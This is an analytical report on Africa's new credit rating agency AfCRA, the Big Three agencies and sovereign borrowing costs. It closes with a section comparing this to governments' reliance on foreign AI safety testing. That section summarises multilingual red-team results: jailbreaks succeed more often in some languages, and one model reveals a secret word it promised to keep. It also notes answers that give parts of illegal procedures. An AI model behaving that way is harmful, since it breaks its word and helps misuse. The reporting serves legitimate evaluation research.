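It is sensible to ask a new agency for historical evidence, but an agency that mainly rates governments needs a very long time to collect it. Suppose a new agency gives 20 African governments a B. Since 1990, about 17 per cent of governments that S&P rated in the B band have defaulted within five years, so three or four of the 20 would be expected to default. If the ratings were one notch too high, the expected number would be about five. But even if the ratings were right, five or more governments would default about one time in four, assuming that defaults are independent. If the 20 governments deserved a CCC, around eight would default, so five years of results could reveal an error that large. The results could not reveal an error of one notch, which is roughly the size of the error that African governments complain about.

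An agency can build a track record faster by rating companies than by rating governments, because there are many more companies and some fail every year. GCR built its business on company ratings, and CariCRIS rated companies for two years before it rated a government. The experience carries over only partly, since knowing how to predict company failures is little help in predicting which governments will hide debt.

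CariCRIS, ACRA, Scope and GCR found enough users to last without Dagong's huge home market or ARC's older business. No challenger clearly succeeded because its ratings were more accurate than the Big Three's. ACRA had no track record when it won its accreditation. CariCRIS kept its recognition after Barbados, and Dagong kept much of its market after selling ratings. Scope comes closest, since it had to show the ECB how its ratings had performed, but it also had to show that it had issued enough of them. The Big Three also kept their licences after giving top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

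Accuracy probably mattered more when the ratings business began. Moody's had been selling its opinions to investors for more than 60 years when US regulators began to rely on designated agencies in 1975, and its early subscribers could cancel if the advice was bad. A new agency that charges the borrower does not face that test until a regulator or a large investor decides to read its ratings.

A regulator's recognition of a rating agency also applies only within its own country. Jamaica can tell its insurers to accept CariCRIS ratings, and African regulators could tell their banks and pension funds to accept those of an African agency, which would give the agency a real business rating local-currency debt. But they have no such power over the funds in London and New York that buy African Eurobonds. CariCRIS has spent two decades gaining recognition in the Caribbean, but foreign holders of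 Barbados's dollar bonds still used ratings from S&P and Moody's.

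## The Africa Credit Rating Agency, from the 2017 mandate to its first months

AfCRA, the African Union's own credit rating agency, opened on 7 October 2026, almost ten years after the Union's first decision on credit ratings. Accounts of the launch include the name of an interim chief executive but no details of shareholders, starting capital or other staff.

### From the mandate to the launch

In January 2017 the African Union's heads of state gave the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) the job of helping governments deal with rating agencies. African governments had set up the APRM in 2003 as a voluntary scheme for reviewing one another's governance, as Cash writes in allAfrica.

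The APRM has mostly acted as the governments' adviser and advocate. With the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), it checks whether the Big Three apply their methods in Africa as they do elsewhere. The check for the second half of 2025 is in the *Africa Sovereign Credit Rating Outlook* (African Peer Review Mechanism, 2026), which the Open Society Foundation paid for. The APRM also sends teams to finance ministries. The team that went to Ghana spent five days there and met the central bank, the securities regulator and a traders' union as well as the ministry (African Peer Review Mechanism, 2024). In public, the APRM took Ghana's side against Moody's in 2022 and Afreximbank's side against Fitch in 2025, before founding the agency that is supposed to rate these borrowers impartially.

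African finance and economy ministers declared in March 2019 that the continent needed its own rater. Polity's *African Union to launch continent's first credit rating agency* (2026) dates African leaders' endorsement of the idea to 2018. Neither group had worked out how the agency would pay for itself or stay independent.

Presidents with their own complaints about ratings continued to call for an African agency. According to the African Peer Review Mechanism, Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, backed the idea at the African Union summit on 5 February 2022, the day after Moody's cut Ghana to Caa1. Three months later Macky Sall, then the Union's chair, called for a pan-African agency because existing ratings were "proving unjust to African countries". Senegal's rating was too high at the time, because Sall's finance ministry was hiding part of the country's debt.

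In July 2023, ministers meeting in Nairobi endorsed a "private-sector driven" agency that would fund itself and operate outside the African Union. President William Ruto of Kenya unveiled it in Addis Ababa in February 2025, as Nigeria Communications Week's *African Union Launches Credit Rating Agency to Promote Regional Economic Integration* reported. At that point it had no headquarters or chief executive, and the APRM was still looking for shareholders.

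The start date then slipped four times. The APRM had planned to open the agency at a summit in June 2025, and when that failed it aimed for September, according to allAfrica's *African Credit Rating Agency to Launch September 2025*. The first sovereign rating was to follow in late 2025 or early 2026 (MFW4A's *African Credit Rating Agency to Launch by September 2025*). In September Mauritius won a competition among member states to host the headquarters, but the agency did not open. By March 2026 the plan was to issue the first ratings by June, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit* (2026). On 13 May the chair of the African Union Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, again promised a June launch (ENA's *Africa Moves to Create Credit Rating Agency to Counter Global Rating Bias* (2026)). In late August an adviser to the Commission gave the date as 5 October, according to Reuters'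 *African Union to launch African credit rating agency in October, adviser says* (2026), and the ceremony took place on 7 October.

Money was probably the main obstacle. IntelliNews' *Africa Credit Rating Agency created to overcome perceived bias against continent* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the APRM was still vetting possible equity partners and reviewing the terms it would offer them. Roland Berger's plan for a European agency collapsed at the same stage.

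### Who may own it

Governments cannot own shares in AfCRA, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026). Earlier versions of the plan were less strict.

| Date | Who could own shares |
|---|---|
| July 2023, Mutize's outline | Smaller African-owned rating agencies, multilateral lenders, national financial institutions |
| 2025, APRM brief | The same, plus African governments, directly or through public institutions |
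| June 2025, press reports | Private investors, not governments |
| October 2026, launch terms | Private investors; governments barred |

Mutize (2023) also expected at least ten member states to sign a treaty founding the agency. The APRM's 2025 brief called AfCRA an "independent and private sector entity", but it listed African governments first among the shareholders and took Afreximbank, which was itself created by treaty, as one of its models.

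The APRM does not seem to have explained publicly why it dropped the governments, but it probably did so because a government that owned part of AfCRA and also bought a rating from it would be the agency's owner, customer and subject at once. Fabricius reports that the African Union and speakers at a Chatham House seminar agreed that the agency had to be a purely private company with no government money.

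The ban may be narrower than it appears. Neither Xinhua nor the other reports on the launch mention whether it covers central banks, state pension funds or multilateral lenders. Governments hold large stakes in Afreximbank and the African Development Bank, so if those banks are allowed to buy shares, governments could still indirectly own much of AfCRA.

Keeping governments out could also make it harder for AfCRA to survive losses. CariCRIS, the Caribbean agency, survived its ten years of losses because public institutions owned much of it and were willing to wait. Private investors have less reason to be patient, and they may want to sell. Moody's bought GCR from its owners, and the launch reports mention no rule to prevent a similar sale of AfCRA.

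Early in 2025, Finance in Africa reported that AfCRA's shareholders would choose its leaders. By the middle of that year there was a shortlist for chief executive, and an appointment was due in the third quarter (MSME Africa's *African Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) set to begin operations in September 2025*). But in October 2026 the African Union named Sifiso Falala as interim head, according to allAfrica's *African Union Names Sifiso Falala Interim CEO of Credit Rating Agency* (2026), probably because the shareholders were not yet in place to make the choice. Until they are, the agency's independence from the Union is promised but not yet established.

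### What it will rate, and what that could earn

AfCRA plans to rate African governments, regional and city authorities, companies and public institutions, and it may rate borrowers outside Africa too. The APRM wants it to concentrate on debt in local currencies, such as bonds sold by banks, state companies and county governments. The APRM estimates that more than 90 per cent of African companies and municipalities have no rating.

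The agency also hopes to serve governments that the Big Three don't rate. The APRM counts 23, but that number is probably out of date. UNECA reported that Guinea received its first rating, a B+ from S&P, in November 2025, and a year later the African Development Bank counted 19 countries with no current rating. Some of the governments AfCRA hoped to serve were turning to the Big Three, which it aims to complement, while it was missing its start dates.

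The agency is to get its income from shareholders at first and then from the borrowers it rates, under the issuer-pays model that the Big Three use. The APRM values the unrated market at more than $46 billion, but that is the total value of the bonds, and a rating agency earns only a fee on them. If fees came to 0.05 per cent of a bond's value, the whole market would bring in $23 million, most of it only once, when the borrowers sold the bonds.

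CariCRIS gives a better idea of what a small agency costs. Its revenue and profit for the year to March 2020 imply that it spent about $1.27 million. If AfCRA ran as cheaply and earned all its revenue from unrated governments, each of the APRM's 23 would have to pay about $55,000 a year. That isn't much for a finance ministry, but a government that sells no bonds abroad has little use for a rating at any price. A small staff would also be stretched. Five analysts could cover all 23 governments if each led on five and acted as back-up on five more, but a rating committee normally has five to seven members, so every analyst would have to vote on every rating.

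In 2023 Mutize suggested that development banks could ease the shortage of customers by encouraging or requiring their clients to get a rating from the African agency. This would bring in fees before AfCRA had a track record, much as Russian regulation did for ACRA. But it would also make companies pay for ratings their lenders had not asked for, and the agency would no longer have to be useful to attract customers.

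Selling advice is another, riskier way to raise money. The APRM's list of services includes advice on environmental, social and governance matters as well as ratings, and Dagong was banned for selling consulting to the companies it rated.

AfCRA presumably needs a licence from Mauritius's Financial Services Commission, which licensed its first rating agency, CARE Ratings Africa, in May 2015. The launch reports do not mention a licence for AfCRA. A licence would not oblige a pension fund in Lagos or a regulator in London to accept its ratings. The Commission is also part of the government of Mauritius, which AfCRA is expected to rate and which is only just investment grade. American regulators likewise oversee the Big Three, which rate the United States, but Mauritius is a much smaller country, and AfCRA's rating of it will attract attention.

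Investors care most about the method, which the APRM has described only in outline. Besides the usual indicators such as growth, debt and reserves, the agency would consider how open a government is about its budget and its data. If AfCRA applied this criterion strictly, it would be an improvement, and it would lower the ratings of quite a few of the governments that asked for the agency. The APRM has also proposed an "Africa-oriented rating scale". Like CariCRIS's regional scale, it would need a conversion table. An African A that corresponds to a BB at S&P would produce good headlines but make comparisons with borrowers in Asia or Latin America harder.

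As of early December 2026, AfCRA does not appear to have published a rating. A month after the launch, Orucho (2026) still described the agency's assessments in the future tense in *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency*.

### Falala's first agency

AfCRA has no record yet, so the best guide to how it might rate is Sovereign Africa Ratings (SAR), the firm founded by its interim head, Falala. SAR opened in Centurion, South Africa, on 23 September 2022 and published its first rating the same day. It rated South Africa BBB with a stable outlook, one notch above the lowest investment grade, while all three big agencies rated the country well below investment grade (Arnoldi (2022), in *Africa's first credit ratings agency launched*).

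The table compares that BBB with other agencies' ratings, at the time and later. The 2022 ratings come from Arnoldi, and those for Scope, the German agency, from FX Empire's list of rating changes. The later ratings for Fitch and Moody's come from the South African government's *Government welcomes Fitch Ratings upgrade for South Africa*.

| Agency | Autumn 2022 | Notches below SAR's BBB | Later rating | Notches below SAR's BBB |
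|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BB- | 4 | BB+ (November 2026) | 2 |
| Fitch | BB- | 4 | BB (June 2026) | 3 |
| Moody's | Ba2 (equal to BB) | 3 | Ba2 (June 2026) | 3 |
| Scope | BB+ | 2 | BB (October 2023) | 3 |

Where an agency rates foreign-currency and local-currency debt separately, these are the foreign-currency ratings. S&P now rates South Africa's rand debt BBB-, only one notch below SAR's rating.

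SAR had some grounds for its view. CountryRisk.io's model also put South Africa in investment grade, and S&P has since closed half of its original gap with SAR. But the first moves after 2022 were negative. S&P changed its outlook from positive to stable in March 2023, and Scope, which had been the most favourable of the four, cut South Africa by a notch that October. SAR affirmed its BBB during the power shortages, which it expected to take 2 per cent off GDP, according to its chief ratings officer, Mosaka. The upgrades came after the government had begun to run growing surpluses before interest payments, which suggests that S&P was responding to a change in the budget rather than correcting a mistake it made in 2022.

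South Africa has not defaulted in the four years since then, but that doesn't show which rating was right, because few governments rated BB or BBB default within five years.

SAR's early work also did not test whether an African agency can earn fees from the borrowers it rates, as AfCRA intends to do. Its rating of South Africa was unsolicited (Sovereign Africa Ratings' *Sovereign Credit Rating* (2022)), and Falala said that his firm took no money from the South African government, to avoid a conflict of interest (Daily Investor).

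The comparison can't extend to Ghana and Uganda, because allAfrica's report on Falala's appointment mentions that SAR has rated both but gives neither the ratings nor the dates. Moody's rated Uganda B3 from May 2024. For Ghana, the date would matter as much as the rating, because a generous rating in September 2022 would have been wrong within three months. When SAR launched, Frontier Africa Reports' *SA gets investment grade rating from new rating agency* cited Ghana's complaint against Moody's as an example of what the new firm objected to.

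Falala's view of a rating agency's purpose should worry investors more than any single rating. He criticised the big firms for not caring how the countries they rate fare "because they feel it is not their responsibility", and he thought it should be part of their mandate. Lenders want accurate ratings, even when publishing them hurts the country. An analyst who feels responsible for the borrower has a reason to delay a downgrade. The Big Three also downgraded Senegal late, though unintentionally.

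According to allAfrica, SAR's method treats natural resources as a separate category, alongside economic strength, public finances, institutions, and environmental and social factors. Minerals can support a government's revenue for decades but also expose it to prices it doesn't control, as Botswana's diamonds have shown. It is not publicly known whether AfCRA will adopt SAR's method, or clear whether Falala will keep running his own firm, which would compete with AfCRA.

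### The case for the agency

In 2024 African borrowers paid about $9 a year for every $100 they borrowed on international markets, against $4.70 in emerging Asia and $6.50 in Latin America, according to OECD estimates quoted in eNCA's *Africa launches own credit agency in bid for cheaper borrowing* (2026). UNECA's deputy executive secretary, Hanan Morsy, put the excess interest at about $75 billion a year in UNECA's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026). That seems to be the UNDP estimate again, but the UNDP figure is a one-off total, made up mostly of new borrowing. As an annual figure it would be almost half of the $163 billion that African countries paid in 2024 to service all their external debt.

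At the launch Youssouf cautioned that AfCRA alone would not cut the cost of capital by much. But the APRM's brief makes lower risk premiums "one of the prime indicators" of the agency's success. If the APRM judges AfCRA by that measure, the agency will probably fail, and it will be under pressure to rate generously in the meantime.

Mutize now argues in allAfrica that AfCRA should help African savers lend to African borrowers rather than compete directly with the Big Three. Pension funds, insurers, banks and sovereign wealth funds on the continent control an estimated $4 trillion, much of it in treasury bills that mature within 90 days and similar short-term investments. Less than $500 billion is in formally rated instruments or borrowers. He expects these investors to lend for longer, and to factories and power stations as well as governments, once they have more ratings to rely on.

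Some of his figures are less reliable than his argument. He says Africa had fewer than 4,000 ratings at the end of 2025, compared with 823,000 in the European Union and more than 2 million in the United States. But his link for the African number leads to GCR's announcement of its 25th anniversary, which was in 2021, so the count must be several years old.

A shortage of ratings is also only one reason African pension funds hold treasury bills. Another is that the bills often pay very well, and few companies could have matched the 35.5 per cent on Ghana's three-month bills at the end of 2022. In the CariCRIS pilot in Trinidad and Tobago, ratings brought small businesses no extra credit, which also suggests that ratings alone are not enough. Mutize's plan would work only if governments borrowed less at home and regulators let pension funds buy rated company debt. A local rater would then be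 useful, and it wouldn't depend on anyone in London or New York.

Cash thinks it is worthwhile for a continent to have its own institution for judging creditworthiness, because so much depends on those judgements. He leaves open whether AfCRA will do this well. AfCRA could address the complaint about dependence, but only if investors use its ratings.

The case also draws on a study by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the Leibniz Institute for Economic Research. Fabricius reports that it found African governments underrated by half a notch to one notch on average. This is a minority result, since Ellis, Lysenko, and Kapstein and colleagues found no such penalty, but the default record is too short to reveal errors of that size. Hannah Wanjie Ryder, who runs the consultancy Development Reimagined, argues more specifically that outside analysts undervalue the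 informal economy and underestimate how far African governments go to avoid default. The second point is testable, because an agency could list the occasions when a government had the excuse and the opportunity to stop paying but paid anyway, and investors could check the list.

### Will investors believe it?

David Lubin of Chatham House, who raised the doubt about Africa rating itself, also argued that a fund manager in London uses ratings to choose between, say, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Philippines. An agency that mainly rates Africa can only help with choices within the continent, and this narrower objection is harder to answer.

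AfCRA's supporters usually reply that it will be strict. "We will issue downgrades where necessary," Mutize told Africa Briefing, and President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria wrote that Africa was "not asking for favourable ratings". Analysts quoted by eNCA say the agency's first test will be downgrading an African government. Jacob Oreki, a management consultant in Kenya, said that without a downgrade "markets will treat it as advocacy".

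That test is easier to pass than it sounds. AfCRA could rate Senegal at the bottom of the scale, as S&P and Moody's have, and lose nothing, because everyone already expects Senegal's bondholders to take losses. A downgrade would be better evidence if it came before the Big Three's, or if it affected a large customer or a stronger borrower such as Mauritius. Even repeated downgrades can fall short, as when CariCRIS downgraded Barbados more than once and was still too optimistic about it.

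AfCRA's defenders can fairly point out that the Big Three also rate their own home country, the United States. Researchers have found that agencies rate their home country about a notch too high. But AfCRA's home would be the whole continent, so a bias of the same size would affect nearly every rating it issued.

Investors could correct for a bias in AfCRA's ratings if they knew how large it was. If they decided that the ratings ran two notches high, they would treat a BBB- as a BB and price the bond accordingly, and the average African government would pay what it pays now. The ratings would still rank African borrowers against one another, which is enough for a pension fund in Nairobi. The few governments that deserved a BBB- would lose out, because an AfCRA rating would not convince investors that they did.

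AfCRA could most quickly show whether its ratings are biased, and by how much, by publishing them beside the Big Three's and explaining each difference. Megatrends Afrika recommends a similar approach, along with outside audits of the method. It also advises starting with a small portfolio and rating governments later, as CariCRIS and GCR did. But AfCRA's sponsors have promised sovereign ratings from the start, and politicians who have waited since 2017 won't want to wait longer while it rates companies and banks.

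Scope's history is a reason for modest expectations of the African agency. Fabricius notes that Scope still has less than 1 per cent of the world market and has not lowered borrowing costs for European issuers, even though the European Central Bank now accepts its ratings.

### Income and backers

AfCRA's issuer-pays model creates the same conflict of interest as the Big Three's, but the conflict would be stronger at AfCRA. One African government's fee is a negligible share of Moody's income. If AfCRA had 20 customers of similar size, each would supply 5 per cent of its income, and it would have to take seriously a finance minister's threat to leave. Large shareholders or a wide base of company ratings could absorb the loss of a customer. Without either, AfCRA might do better to rate governments unasked and free of charge, as SAR did with South Africa, and to earn its income from companies.

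The identity of the shareholders could do more damage. The APRM expected support from African multilateral lenders, including the African Development Bank and Afreximbank, and its plan allowed such lenders to own shares. Afreximbank has lent to Ghana, Zambia, Malawi and Senegal, all countries that AfCRA would want to rate. If a government stopped paying the bank, AfCRA would have to decide whether this counted as a default. As a shareholder, Afreximbank would have a large interest in that decision, and it has already ended its contract with Fitch after a disagreement on the same question.

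The APRM vetted AfCRA's potential shareholders, but it was hardly a neutral judge of the bank, since it had called Fitch's treatment of the bank flawed within two days of the downgrade. A better protection would be a published list of owners and a rule that AfCRA does not rate a shareholder or vary its definition of default for one. Muhumuza, quoted from a symposium on the subject in allAfrica's *Africa's Fight With Global Credit Ratings*, warned that if investors suspect political influence "we will not solve the problem, we will deepen it". Suspicion of commercial influence would also deepen the problem.

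### The cheaper course

On 25 November 2026, seven weeks after AfCRA opened, the African Development Bank launched a Sovereign Credit Rating Initiative in Abidjan to help governments get better ratings from the agencies that investors already use. The African Legal Support Facility, a body hosted by the bank that advises governments on debt and contracts, will run it. The initiative offers training, tools and advice to governments that have ratings and to those seeking a first one, and it aims to improve their financial data and coordination between ministries. The bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, said it "will not engineer a rating" but would strengthen what a rating is based on, according to allAfrica's *AfDB Launches Initiative to Strengthen Africa's Sovereign Credit Rating Capacity* (2026).

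UNDP has been doing similar work since 2023 with money from Japan. In September 2025 it published recommendations for improving the rating process (UNDP (2025)) and held a two-day workshop for officials in Ghana (UNDP (2025)). Ghana needed the workshop because the APRM's team had found its finance ministry badly organised.

Evidence that this help raises ratings is thin. In December 2025 UNDP, UNECA and the APRM welcomed a series of better ratings and credited them partly to "constructive engagements" with the agencies (Polity, *UNDP, UN ECA and African Peer Review Mechanism welcome African credit ratings*, 2025). All three bodies run or support such engagement. The other reasons they gave look stronger. Zambia moved up from selective default to CCC+ because it had reached restructuring agreements on 94 per cent of its external debt. Nigeria and Uganda, where the three bodies mentioned engagement,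 got better outlooks but no upgrades, and both had also improved their public finances.

South Africa's case shows that much of a rating depends on things workshops cannot change. The country has good statistics and officials who have dealt with the agencies since 1994, yet it spent years in speculative grade. Fitch upgraded it in 2026 because it was running budget surpluses before interest payments and its debt showed signs of stabilising. Fitch also viewed favourably the debt's average maturity of more than ten years and the country's low share of foreign-currency borrowing.

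The Democratic Republic of the Congo is at the other extreme. Its income per head was $511 in 2023, and income is among the heaviest factors in the agencies' scorecards. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung study calculates that most African countries would need Mauritius's income of $10,552 per head to gain a single notch from income alone. Lysenko's estimates for S&P imply a larger gain, about three and a half notches for a country that went from Madagascar's income to that of Mauritius. On either estimate, the Congolese finance ministry can't achieve such a gain by responding to the agencies faster, but it can stop analysts from assuming the worst where figures are missing.

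Better data can also lower a rating, as it did in Senegal. A ministry can expect to gain from better data only if the true figures are better than the analysts' guesses, and ministers rarely know in advance whether they are.

Even so, the cheaper course has a clear advantage for governments close to investment grade. According to Fabricius, South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire and Benin were rated just below it in 2025. Jaramillo and Tejada found that crossing that line is the only step worth a lot. Most of that benefit can come only from a Big Three upgrade, because foreign funds' mandates refer to those agencies' ratings. If training and better statistics brought Benin's upgrade forward by one year, they would probably save the country more than AfCRA could in the agency's first ten years.

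For a government rated B-, one more notch from S&P is worth little, and neither AfCRA nor the African Development Bank's training will change its Eurobond costs much. AfCRA might help such a government's companies borrow from local pension funds, which the bank's training doesn't try to do. For a country with no rating, the bank's help with a first application to S&P is worth more than an AfCRA rating if the government wants to sell Eurobonds, but an AfCRA rating might be enough if it borrows only at home.

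The two efforts should stay separate, because advisers who help a ministry present its accounts can't also judge them. The bank is on the APRM's list of likely supporters of AfCRA. If it took a stake in the agency, it would be coaching governments for their ratings while earning a share of the fees those governments pay to be rated.

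## States that rely on foreign tests of AI systems: what carries over from credit ratings

Governments also depend on outsiders to judge the risks of AI systems. AI evaluation tests what a system can do and how it behaves, including whether it could cause serious harm. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own systems first, and a few governments and non-profit groups also test some of them. Most other governments, including nearly all of Africa's, have only what these testers publish.

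### Which governments can test

Governments that test AI systems work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government now coordinates it. Counting all 27 EU states, the network covers 35 of the United Nations' 193 members. A few of the other 158, China above all, have the expertise to test models themselves.

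An institute can belong to the network without running tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the records of the network's three published joint tests, from November 2024 to July 2025, to identify what each institute did.

| Institute | Joint tests with a recorded role | Tests in which it ran models | Tests it led or added new parts to |
|---|---|---|---|
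| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The account of the first test names only the three institutes that led it, so the other members could score at most two. As far as the documents show, the Kenyan and Canadian institutes never ran a model. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either institute wanted to do more.

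Governments seldom publish the results of their own tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, single out the UK institute for publishing a fair amount about its methods and findings, though still only a limited part of them. They put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The US government's centre has far fewer resources. Among the non-profit testers, METR employs roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Worldwide, probably only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the most capable systems.

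### Kenya's institute and its neighbours

Kenya was the only African country to join the network at its launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but they found no public record that it has its own computing power. The two joint reports in which Kenya had a recorded role each list four Kenyan authors and 12 from Singapore.

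Kenya's part in the joint tests has grown. In the early 2025 language test, its staff judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the July test, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute still ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its rules.

Foreign funders pay for most AI research in Kenya, and the country has no single AI law, according to the International Science Council (2026). In September 2026 the government signed a cooperation declaration with Anthropic, days after the company named Kenya in a threat report (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The government was also drafting an AI safety declaration with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries, and wants to lead African work on protecting children from AI risks, according to Capital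 FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

Other African bodies are starting up, but their published aims are standards, advice and training. Eswatini has launched a standards centre that is meant to reduce dependence on external assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on AI rules (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*). The Kenyan university JKUAT became a founding member of a UN-supported AI training network that opened in Geneva in July (JKUAT, 2026). The African Union does not appear to have announced a shared testing institute that would be an AI counterpart to AfCRA.

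### One test in ten languages

The language test that ended in February 2025 is useful evidence on whether results from one country hold in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They machine-translated the prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the translations.

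Singapore's institute then gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose files anyone can download and run. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Speakers of each language checked those judgements and overruled the model where they disagreed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and on jailbreaking prompts in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

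The two models' scores also differed more in Kiswahili than in most languages, by up to 31 points in one category. Three of the five categories had only 100 prompts each, and the institutes used the results of a single run. A ten-point gap could therefore be due to chance, though a 31-point gap almost certainly isn't.

The Kenyan team's notes describe the answers behind the scores. Some Kiswahili answers included part of an illegal procedure before saying that it was illegal. One model promised not to reveal a secret word, then revealed it. Models sometimes answered in English or just repeated the question. The AI judge also made mistakes. It recorded one answer as "no refusal" although the answer began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

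Weak safeguards are a problem for richer countries too. The Japanese institute got one model to break its rules with 63.7 per cent of jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, against 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. French differed from English by only about one point on average, but by 6 to 10 points, in both directions, on particular sets of prompts.

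The test therefore shows that language changes the results, often by more than an average suggests. It reveals much less about local context, because the institutes translated the same prompts for everyone. Translation may miss differences in law, for example. Some prompts meant to catch misuse made no sense in Canada, where T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016.

The July test, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), went further by covering AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and the risks of leaked data, fraud and cyberattacks. Kenya's ten tasks added risks that its own staff had chosen. Adan and colleagues report that AI judges and human reviewers disagreed in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

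In the earlier test, the AI judge had seemed reliable in Kiswahili, disagreeing with people no more than 5 per cent of the time. Tasks for agents are harder to score, which probably explains much of the rise in disagreement in the next test. But the Japanese institute reports that the human reviewers in the earlier test could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own, and some may have gone along with it. A tester who trusted the low figure would have been badly prepared for the next test.

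### What a shared African institute would need

To spread the ability to test AI systems, Adan and colleagues want international bodies to pay for permanent institutions in Africa that have several years of funding, their own computing power and the authority to decide what to test. They also want developers to offer access that lasts for years, including access to a model's internal workings when a test requires it.

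*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) starts from the risk and proposes a treaty that would require developers of the largest models to undergo audits. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development. A state without an institute could then rely on the network's findings as a party to the treaty, rather than on whatever the testers release to outsiders. The paper leaves global inequality outside its scope, and its plan does not require a new institute in each region.

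Adan and colleagues do not estimate the cost of what they recommend, but the British figures can be used for a rough estimate. The UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, nearly 70 times what the Caribbean rating agency CariCRIS spent in a year. Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, it would come to £1.2 million each. An institute with 20 technical staff would need about £13 million at the same cost per head, or £240,000 from each member. The true cost could be lower, because British salaries are higher than most African ones.

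Useful work can also cost far less. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects. In one, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. South African researchers built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, without dedicated funding, using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Neither project tested for dangerous abilities.

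That suggests a division of labour between foreign and local testers. Whether a model can write a computer virus doesn't depend on where the tester lives, so an African government could reasonably rely on British findings. British testers are badly placed to judge whether the model's safeguards hold in Kiswahili or Hausa, but local researchers can check this cheaply. African governments would still depend on foreigners to test for the worst harms, as they would depend on the Big Three for Eurobond ratings after AfCRA's launch.

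Access to AI models is harder to buy than computing power. None of the programmes that gave the 12 projects free computing or model access renewed automatically, and none of the commercial providers made public its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term grants and credits. None of the projects documented access to the internal workings of a company's closed model or to any model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect release decisions.

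Adan and colleagues conclude that African evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing and model access never became more than partly independent. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource but a company's credits as only partly so. That distinction is fair while the grant lasts, since the company can withdraw its credits at any time, but it matters less once the grant runs out.

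They may also understate what Kenya can already do. They found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the language test, but the prompts and scoring measures are in a public toolkit and both models are free to download, so the Kenyan institute could repeat the test next week with rented computers and its own reviewers. It lacks the money to do so regularly, and it had no say in the test's original design.

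### Who stands where in the comparison

Specialists in AI evaluation already cite credit ratings as a warning about who pays for evaluations. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from evidence about credit ratings and AI tests.

| | Credit ratings | AI evaluation | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | African governments | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Inference |
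| Home bias | Favours the rater's own country | Could favour the tester's own companies | Inference |
| How mistakes come to light | Defaults | Seldom, for the worst harms | Inference |
| What the judge needs | Largely public statistics | Access that the developer controls | Inference |
| How long a finding lasts | Often a year or more | Sometimes only days or weeks | Inference |
| Who pays | The borrower | Often the developer | Kalkar and colleagues, whose work is discussed below |

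When Ghana's finance ministry attacked Moody's, it was objecting to a rating of its own government. In AI evaluation, the developer is the one being assessed. The Kenyan government is more like a pension fund in Nairobi that holds foreign bonds and uses Moody's ratings because it cannot audit the issuers.

A government that relies on foreign AI tests is in the position of an investor who relies on credit ratings, so it should not want a lenient tester. Ghana stood to gain from a generous rating, at least for a while, but a pension fund that trusts such a rating loses money. Kenya is likewise worse off if a lenient tester approves a chatbot that helps fraudsters in Kiswahili. The long argument over whether ratings are too low for Africa therefore has no close counterpart in AI testing. GCR's national scales are a better precedent because they provide local information that the Big Three's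 global scale does not. Similarly, a ministry cannot tell from English test results which model is safest for Kiswahili speakers.

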